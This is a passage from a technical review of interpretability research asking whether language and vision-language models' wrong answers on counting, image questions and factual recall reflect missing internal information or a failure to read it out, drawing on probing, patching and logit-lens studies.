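In Llama-3.2-1B, the input to the block changes with the length, although Venkatesh describes it as constant. A probe reads the length almost perfectly from the hidden states at that depth, and only the top-ranked number stays the same. If the hidden states do contain a count, the model hasn't converted it into a preference for the right number by layer 14, so the failure begins before the supposed overwriting.

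### Removing the block

Venkatesh also tested whether the block causes the wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, he set the output of the layer 14 MLP to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, he replaced the output of the layer 26 MLP with its average over lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
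| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the block corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. At lengths 9 to 11 the model still output 8, so other parts of the network must also produce that number. The block influences which wrong answer the model gives for longer lists. The failure to recover a correct count doesn't prove that the count is absent from the model, since zeroing the block gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

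The 3B model provides the best evidence for overwriting. Its normal answer to lists of ten to fifteen apples was 14. With the averaged block, its answers rose with the length of the list and were never off by more than one. The replacement was the same for every list, so it can't have supplied these answers. Some signal that tracks the list must therefore reach the output by other routes, and the block normally overrides it. Setting the block to zero worked less well and left the answer at 14 for lists of ten, twelve and fifteen. The signal could still be the length of the list rather than a count of apples.

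### The same question in larger models

Confusing count with length causes no error when the question asks for the length of the list. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many items were in lists of 3 to 15 words. Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly for every list of ten common words but for only 5% of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer twelve.

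On lists of common words that the models got wrong, a probe trained by Ait Hou and colleagues found the true length 85% to 96% of the time. Always guessing the most frequent length would have been right at most 26% of the time. This is stronger evidence than Venkatesh's, because it concerns the errors themselves. But when the probe was trained on lists of up to ten words, it predicted about ten for every longer list, so it had not learned a scale that continues past the lengths in its training data.

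They also looked for a late block they could change to fix the errors. Multiplying one MLP's output by −0.5 corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar mistakes. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. If a late block only suppressed the right answer, disabling it should do much less damage. Having the models list the items before giving the total removed nearly all the errors in the three models tested, though listing also gives them more computation.

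Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes the errors to the output matrix instead. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B how many cats or other things a passage mentioned, varying the count separately from the passage's length and the number of distracting animals. Probes predicted the count with an R² of 0.997, but they used an average over the positions where the animals appeared, so Garcia had already picked out what to count. The count's direction was nearly perpendicular to the output weights for digits, but that alone is weak evidence because a random direction would be too.

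Retraining only the output weights for nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% in free text. Training small changes to the attention layers raised free-text accuracy to 83.1%. The output matrix is therefore at most part of the problem, and much of the information about the count may not reach the last position in usable form. However, the attention layers may also have become better at counting, since they were trained on it.

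### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Datta and colleagues, reports similar overwriting when models count letters in a word. The study covers base and post-trained versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. On 10,000 questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

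Probes tested on unseen words recovered the letter count more than 80% of the time in most layers at the end of the word. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Some of the information is therefore lost between the two positions, before any late layer can suppress it. Longer words tend to contain a given letter more often, so word length may have helped these probes, as list length may have helped Venkatesh's.

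Datta and colleagues looked for suppression by using the logit lens to track how far the model's wrong answer led the right one in probability. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLPs in the last two layers and the last layer's attention together widened the gap by about 21 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP alone added about 7.5 points. But they measured this on about 100 questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to lead by the end. If numbers get little probability until the last few layers, as in Venkatesh's trace, the gap will open in those layers regardless of where the error began.

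They also ran activation patching between prompts such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada". No single attention head carried the count to the answer. However, patching one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made the answer worse, which supports some late suppression. They did not test a repair, so the study has no counterpart to the 3B result, in which changing one block brought the answers close to correct.

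### How far current models can count

Most models can now count ten repeated words. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, without tools, on strings such as "a, a, a" and estimated the longest string each could usually count exactly. The limit was 352 words for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, 317 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest was 627, for the older Claude Opus 4. For Llama-3.2-1B, the model in the layer trace above, it was only two.

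Format still matters in strong models. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and for the median model, reasoning did not change the limit. They suggest that a written tally helps little when the items are identical, because the model can't tell which item each entry in the tally refers to.

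What happens inside a model beyond its limit is less clear. In the six open models, probe predictions from an early layer still rose with the true count, but no probe gave the exact number more than 11% of the time. But Dai and Fan had trained these probes on shorter lists, and Ait Hou and colleagues found that such probes fail on longer lists even where the length can be decoded. The models' own answers were also exactly right slightly more often than the probes' predictions. Only probes trained on the longer lists could show whether the exact count is gone.

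## Questions about images: failing to see or failing to use what was seen

A model that answers questions about images can fail to perceive something in the ordinary sense. If it calls a red traffic light green, it may not have detected the colour, or it may have detected it and still answered wrongly. In most vision-language models, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these vectors into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them together with the question. The image usually comes before the question, so the hidden states at the image's positions contain only information from the image.

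Several studies from 2026 conclude that vision-language models encode images well enough and that their errors arise when they produce an answer. The evidence for this is good for colours and materials but weaker for whether an object is present. The evidence on which way a pedestrian is walking suggests instead that the models don't encode the direction well enough.

### Sorting errors into three kinds

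In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined 200 errors from each of three open models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in an image. The absent objects in these questions are ones that often appear alongside the objects shown.

Zhang first classed an error as a prior override if the wrong answer matched the model's prior, which Zhang took to be "yes" for LLaVA-1.5-7B and "no" for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. For the remaining errors, Zhang applied the logit lens at the last position. An error was "encoded but disconnected" if the right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer, and a perception failure otherwise.

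| | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior override | 26% | 79% | 42% |
| Encoded but disconnected | 74% | 9% | 8% |
| Perception failure | 0% | 12% | 50% |
| *All errors with the right answer first in a middle layer* | 74.5% | 91.0% | 68.5% |

An error in the direction of the prior therefore counts as a prior override whether or not the middle layers held the right answer. This rule strongly affects each category's share of the errors. In LLaVA, the right answer ranked first in a middle layer for 149 errors. Of these, 148 are in the "encoded but disconnected" group, so only one is among the 52 prior overrides. If the rule ignored the prior, the other 51 prior overrides would be perception failures, and the share of perception failures in LLaVA would rise from 0% to 25.5%.

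Without the rule about priors, Qwen would change in the opposite way, with "encoded but disconnected" growing from 9% of its errors to about 90%. At least 140 of its 158 prior overrides must have had the right answer in a middle layer, or the total could not reach 91%.

The last row of the table is slightly inconsistent with the others. If perception failures make up 12% and 50% of errors, at most 88% and 50% can be errors with the right answer in a middle layer. Zhang notes that the shares depend on which layers are searched. In another run, perception failures made up 9% of Qwen's errors and 27.5% of InternVL3's, which removes the inconsistency.

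The choice of prior is also questionable. Zhang describes LLaVA as leaning towards "yes", but 74% of its errors were wrong "no" answers. If its prior had been set to "no", all of these errors would have counted as prior overrides.

It is also unclear whether LLaVA's middle layers encode the right answer at all. When the model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers ranked the right answer, "yes", first in all 148 cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they ranked "no" first in only one of 52 cases. Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every image would produce almost the same pattern without any information about the object. Ruling this out would require comparing the middle layers on questions the model correctly answered "yes" with those it correctly answered "no".

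The results of Zhang's repair are ambiguous in the same way. Adding the scores from layer 12 to LLaVA's final scores corrected 122 of 142 "encoded but disconnected" errors and none of 51 prior overrides. But any constant push towards "yes" will correct wrong "no" answers and leave wrong "yes" answers unchanged. The repair also corrected six of seven perception failures, where the middle layers supposedly lacked the right answer. Zhang does not claim a practical gain, and reports that applying a single repair to every question did not raise accuracy.

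### Why the patching result is weak evidence

Zhang also used activation patching to test whether the middle-layer signal causes the answer. For each error, Zhang replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from a question that the model had answered correctly. The two questions had opposite right answers, so the patch could not correct the error just by carrying over the other question's answer. At any one layer and position, the patch corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the signal accompanies the right answer without influencing the output.

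However, this design would probably give a null result even if the patched state completely controlled the answer. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the model outputs "no". The donor must then be a question that the model correctly answers "no". If the patch transfers the donor's answer, the model outputs "no" again, so the patch appears to have no effect. Patching questions that the model got right would be more informative, because a state that controls the answer would then change it.

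Zhang found one exception, an attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3. Patching it corrected 13 of 50 errors in one sample and 16 of 50 in another. By the same logic, these corrections are unlikely to come from the donor's answer. Random noise of the same size corrected 7 of 50, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the head's normal output.

The position of the patch also matters. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used images with altered colours, such as a blue banana, and patched in hidden states from an image with the usual colour. Patching only the last position changed the answer from the altered colour to the usual one in 0% to 1% of cases, while patching all the image positions changed it in 51% to 84%, depending on the model. The colour information was still spread across the image positions at the patched layers,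 so a null result from a single position is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Colours, materials and shapes

An image of a blue banana is the visual counterpart of a story that contradicts common sense. At the last layer, the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested scored the colour in the image higher than the object's usual colour for 58% to 96% of 493 images, and favoured the usual colour for the rest.

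Probes read the colour from early layers with an AUC above 0.86, and they did almost as well on images where the models answered from their prior instead of the image. This is good evidence that the models had encoded the colour even when they failed to report it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that the final gap between the two colours' logits predicted success much better than the strength of the encoding did, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.20. That comparison adds little, because the gap between the logits is nearly the same thing as the answer.

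In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such failures are in ordinary photographs. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images and applied the logit lens to the image positions that covered the object. In every layer, they ranked the right word, such as "red", against the alternatives, and a classifier used these ranks to decide whether the evidence was present. A second classifier checked whether the model had registered the object itself.

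Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Together, the classifiers had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.91. When the researchers covered the objects in heavy noise, the detection rate for LLaVA fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, so the classifiers depended on what was in the picture.

Some detections may still be false, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% on the share of errors where the evidence was present. They added moderate noise to the objects and measured how often the classifiers then found no evidence. For LLaVA, the published bound implies a rate of about 69%. If the classifiers recognise truly missing evidence at least that often, it was missing in at most 22.5% of all errors (the 15.6% without detected evidence, divided by that rate) and present in at least 77.5%.

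The assumption is reasonable but could fail, because a classifier might guess an object's typical colour from its identity, such as red for a fire engine. Noise hides the identity as well as the colour, but a model that failed to encode only the colour would still recognise the fire engine, so the classifier could still guess red. The classifiers would then fail to detect missing evidence more often than they do in the noise test, and the true share could be below the bound.

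The researchers also increased the model's attention to the part of the image that contained the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had detected evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The difference supports their distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained. Since they looked for evidence at the image positions, the failure could have happened at any later point in processing.

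### Listing the evidence and then ignoring it

What a model writes can also show what it has perceived. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars of different colours. They counted a response as correct if it mentioned the different possibilities or asked which car the question referred to. The table gives the share of ambiguous questions to which each model gave only one answer.

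| | Question only | Model lists candidates first | Candidates marked in image | Marked image plus procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

For the last column, the models were told to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide. They still answered at least 99% of the questions that had only one candidate, so this procedure did not simply make them ask for clarification every time.

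The abstract attributes a rate above 95% to models that list the candidates correctly, but that figure comes from the first column, where the models were not asked to list anything. The relevant figures are in the second column, where four of the five models still gave a single answer to between about half and 85% of the questions, often after naming several candidates. Because the models wrote out the evidence themselves, this shows more directly than a probe that the information was available to them.

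It is less clear that the models failed to use what they saw. People also often answer such a question by naming the most prominent car. The procedure probably specified what to do when several candidates fit, so part of its effect may come from explaining the task.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the stage of an activity, such as whether a tool had touched an object yet. For photographs of objects changing state, average accuracy rose from 26.7% with a plain question to 80.0% when the prompt gave the relevant distinction and described how to check it. The models must therefore have perceived much of what they needed, although part of the gain came from having fewer options. In a matched comparison, naming the two possible stages raised accuracy from 26.3% to 55.7%, and adding the description raised it to 76.7%. For drawing and craft, adding the description to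 the names lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 42.9%.

### Blinkers, bicycles and pedestrians

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure in the same models. They used a driving simulator to make sets of traffic images that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They tested six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and trained linear probes on every layer, from the vision encoder to the end of the language model. They call a failure perceptual when the probe fails at the last layer, and cognitive when the probe succeeds there but the model answers wrongly.

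The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models with objects 5 metres away, or 10 metres away for the question about the side of the road. Guessing would score 20% on the counting question and 50% on the others.

| Question | Models' answers | Probe on the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | 87.0–100% | 94.8–100% |
| How many traffic barrels are ahead? | 74.2–90.5% | 96.1–98.4% |
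| On which side of the road is the pedestrian? | 63.0–100% | 97.9–100% |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 50.0–100% | 89.2–100% |
| In which direction is the bicycle moving? | 38.0–50.0% | 75.0–87.0% |
| In which direction is the pedestrian walking? | 45.0–53.0% | 60.5–66.7% |

The clearest readout failure is on the questions about blinkers. InternVL3.5 answered 50.0% of them correctly, while a probe on its last hidden state scored 99.9%. The model computes its answer from that same vector, so the information was lost in the last step. A model that always named the same side would also score 50%, so the cause could be either a threshold offset or a misdirected readout.

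Results from two versions of another model, VST, suggest that training can repair such a readout. The model was right about the blinkers 58% of the time after supervised training and 81% of the time after further reinforcement learning. The probe scored 98.1% on the first version and 99.7% on the second, so the information was already in the model before reinforcement learning.

To find out why models fail even when they have the relevant information, Theodoridis and colleagues trained sparse classifiers on the models' output scores, using only a few of the roughly 150,000 tokens. Many of these classifiers closed most of the gap between model and probe by using words close in meaning to the answers, such as "none" for "no". The models may have divided the probability of the right answer among several such words, so that a wrong answer scored higher. In other cases the useful tokens had nothing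 to do with the question, and the researchers warn that the classifier may then be exploiting regularities in the simulated images.

The main probes learned from simulated images too, so they could have the same weakness. The researchers tested them on simulated towns absent from training and, for two questions, on real photographs. On the photographs, the probes detected whether pedestrians were present with 81.5% to 97.6% accuracy and counted them with 61.5% to 90.4% accuracy. The study didn't test the blinker probes on real photographs, so the evidence for its most striking gap between probe and answer comes only from simulated images.

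### When the visual representation lacks the distinction

Questions about a pedestrian's direction best support the opposing view, that the model's representation of the image is at fault. The models' answers were at chance, and the probes did little better. The researchers also tried probes that kept the left and right halves of the image separate, in case averaging over the image had destroyed the information. Direction then became somewhat readable in the middle of the vision encoder, mainly in two models and only at 5 metres. It faded in later layers, so a better output step could hardly fix the answers.

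For bicycles, the error arises partly between the vision encoder and the language model's last position. At short range, the direction was often clear from the arrangement of the vectors in the vision encoder, but the language model converted only some of this information into a form that a probe could read at the last position.

Distance also weakens the representation. At about 20 metres and beyond, the probes that kept the two halves separate detected almost nothing about the direction of a bicycle, and the vision encoders retained too little about the blinkers for the language model to identify which one was on. At 30 metres a pedestrian covers only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image, and the models often shrink large images, which reduces that number further.

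*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 vision encoders and cautions that its near-chance results may reflect the limits of its probes, which used averaged features. This is less of a concern at the last layer of a language model, where only a linear step remains, so information that no linear probe could find cannot affect the answer. Even there, a probe trained on 800 images may miss a weak signal.

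The evidence for failures to use visual information is therefore strongest for the colour, material and shape of a clearly visible object. Such failures also seem common for small counts and for the position of a nearby object or light. On counting, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Pang and colleagues that also places the bottleneck in the step from the internal count to the number word. Failures of perception are more likely when the answer depends on which way something faces or on a detail that covers few pixels. When the question is whether an object is present, the probes in the driving study show good perception at close range, but Zhang's sorting cannot show how many of the errors on POPE come from the decision.

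## Facts a model has stored but does not state

A model can answer a question about an image or a story from the evidence in its input, but to say who wrote a certain book, it has to rely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. This adds another possible source of error, because the weights may hold a fact that never reaches the hidden states for a particular question. Alternatively, the hidden states may represent the fact, but the readout fails to extract it. The first is an error of representation, even though the model has learned the fact.

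There is good evidence that models store many facts they fail to state. There is weaker evidence that when a model gives a wrong answer, the right one is already in its hidden states. Researchers often call both cases "hidden knowledge".

### How facts became the main example

Factual questions suit this research because their answers are short and easy to check. They also need little reasoning, so errors are unlikely to come from a faulty intermediate step.

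Safety concerns also motivated this research. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained on human ratings may make errors the raters can't detect. They therefore tried to tell whether a statement is true from a model's hidden states, without using labels or the model's answers. Their method searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

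*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023) identified directions in models' internal activity associated with correct statements and shifted the activity along them to make answers more truthful. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, and supported this with causal tests. But a model may recognise a true statement in its prompt and still be unable to produce it when asked.

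### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Later work examined answers that the models wrote themselves. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They probed the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier probes had mostly used the last token of the prompt or the response.

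The table gives AUCs on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. P(True) is the probability that a model responds "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

| Score | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| P(True) for the answer | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
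| Probe at the answer's last token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The best probe beat the best output score by 0.10 for Mistral but only 0.04 for Llama. The probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did about as well as the output scores, probably in part by detecting which questions were hard. Detecting difficulty helps predict errors, but a model can represent that a question is hard without representing the answer.

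The probes also depended on the task they were trained on. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on another, the probes rarely did better than the output logits, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as answering factual questions.

To see whether the probe could find right answers that the model usually didn't give, they sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe rated highest. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tested. Some of the largest gains, 30 to 40 percentage points, came on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. These gains are less impressive than they look, because taking the most frequent answer fails on such questions by definition, and even picking an answer at random would do better.

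### Ranking answers to the same question

A probe that only detects hard questions gives every answer to a question the same score, so it cannot rank them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this to define knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and count the pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

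K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

K depends on the score used to rank the answers, and it is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score. A threshold offset cannot produce this result because it changes neither K nor the AUC.

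One of their examples asks Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
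| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | *3/8* | *5/8* | *8/8* |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher generation probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" has a higher one than none, so K is 3/8. P(True) orders five pairs correctly, not counting its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe orders all eight correctly and ranks "Volvo Buses" first, although the model never generated that answer in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time.

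The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but this is still a modest form of knowledge. Its scores estimate each answer's probability of being correct, and all six are below 0.5, so a yes-or-no classifier with a 0.5 cutoff would have rejected the right answers too. "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had a language model grade them all. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

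The probe had a higher average K than any of three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap to the best external score was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 against 0.50. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could often recognise answers that they were unlikely to generate.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9%, the model never produced a correct answer, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. If both figures are shares of all questions, the probe succeeded on about one in six of the questions where every sample was wrong. On the rest, it did not rank the reference answer first, so the model may not have known it.

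The 9% may include some lucky rankings, because the reference answers come from a database while the wrong candidates come from the model, and some of those are probably malformed. Adding a well-formed wrong answer from the same database would show how often the probe ranks a database answer first even when it is wrong.

The design also limits what we can conclude about the readout. To score "Volvo Buses", the probe uses a hidden state computed after the model receives both the question and that answer, and seeing the answer may help the model retrieve the fact. When the model answers on its own, it has only the question, and its hidden states may contain nothing about Volvo Buses. Comparing the probe's score with the probability of generating the answer therefore mixes differences in recall with differences in readout. The probe's lead over P(True) is better evidence of a readout failure,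 because P(True) also uses the proposed answer. Even so, the probe, unlike P(True), had the benefit of training on labelled answers to the same kinds of question.

### Testing storage by behaviour

*Inside-Out* required access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only the answers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in its original setting. For example, the model has to continue the opening of a Wikipedia article that is cut off just before the name or date in question. In a second version, a direct question replaces the last, unfinished sentence. The model answers without reasoning first, and it passes if more than half of its gradable responses to either version are right.

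"Encoded" here means that the weights hold the fact in a form that the right text can bring out. A probe may still fail to recover the fact from the hidden states for a bare question, because the article text, about 116 words on average, gives the model many more cues than the question does.

A fact counted as known only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two direct questions asked for the item that comes second in the article, and two reverse questions asked for the item that comes first. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

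By these definitions, the strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, the figure fell to 11% or 12%. Failures to recall encoded facts made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors, and a larger share in stronger models. Failures to encode facts mattered more in small models. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

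Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and recalling 66% (0.9⁴), even though all the tests were equally hard. Real tests of the same fact are not independent, so the effect must be smaller, but it could also exaggerate the difference between rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively.

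Comparisons under a single rule avoid this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models had therefore learned an association that worked in both directions, at least when the answer was among the options.

When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This supports the idea that the models retrieved stored facts instead of guessing, although facts that fail the storage test are probably also harder to infer.

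### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

Recalling where a band first played doesn't require a chain of deductions, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When the model's reasoning was replaced with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation matters, not just the switch to reasoning mode. But filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

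The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name. When it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own reasoning, leaving out statements that revealed the answer. The model again named the right king, while filler of the same length did not help. Across questions, lists of facts like this recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

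The related facts a model states while reasoning can be false, and its final answer is then less likely to be right. On one dataset, 71.1% of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions account for part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same question.

These results fit an error in the representation better than an error in the readout. Filler and related facts both act before the answer, by giving the model more steps or better cues for retrieval. If the hidden states for the bare question had already contained the answer, changing the last step of the readout should have been enough to recover it. A readout failure is still possible, since extra steps could also help the model use information already in its hidden states. Models may not do this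 well by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models did not reason at their best when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning could improve their reasoning on this task.

Another way to establish that a model has stored a fact is to check its training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities that appear exactly once in that text. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, while a linear probe scored 84%. Ye, Kim and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express.

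The two figures measure different things. The probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct, and it could do so without any information about which option is right. The probe scored 82% for frequent entities, almost the same as for rare ones, while the model's accuracy rose to 87%. Ye and colleagues caution that the absolute values are not comparable, and base their argument on how each measure ranks across conditions. A single mention in the training text also shows only that the model encountered the entity, and the model may have retained nothing about it.

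### What hidden states add

If a model's hidden states contain private information about its own knowledge, they should predict its errors better than another model's hidden states can. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden state at the end of the question from either that model or another.

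On full test sets, a model's own states did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's states did. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs of difficulty in one model's states also predicted the other's errors. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states were better predictors in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as we would expect if it came from retrieving facts. A model's own states had no advantage in mathematics.

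The private signal is weak. In a comparison that also included a larger model, using a model's own states instead of another model's raised AUC on these questions by 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original models, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that the probes on their own states had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57. The selection of questions also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage. The first model always fails when the other succeeds, so any sign in the other model's states that it will succeed becomes misleading. The gain still requires that the states contain something specific to each model, but it overstates how much a model's own states add.

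*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared output scores with internal measures on several datasets. For Qwen2-7B, the output score P(True) had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard question sets, while a simple internal classifier had 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, P(True) fell to 0.48, while the internal classifier had 0.93.

Models learn popular misconceptions from people as strong priors. A model gives such a falsehood a high probability both when it answers and when it judges the answer, so neither output score reveals the error. Misconceptions are the clearest case in which hidden states separate true claims from false ones but output scores do not.

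It is less clear that the probes detect truth in general. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, close to guessing. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for most larger models. Answer length explained almost nothing, but a probe could still learn how misconceptions are typically phrased. Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and steering the opposite way raised it to 61%. Random directions had little effect, so the probe's direction does influence answers, but most errors remained.

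Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built the strongest output-based error detector they could by combining the text of the question and answer, token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. They then added hidden states. In one cybersecurity task, the model had to name the catalogue code for an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if the code did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The table gives AUCs for detecting errors.

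| | Outputs and text | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, codes | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

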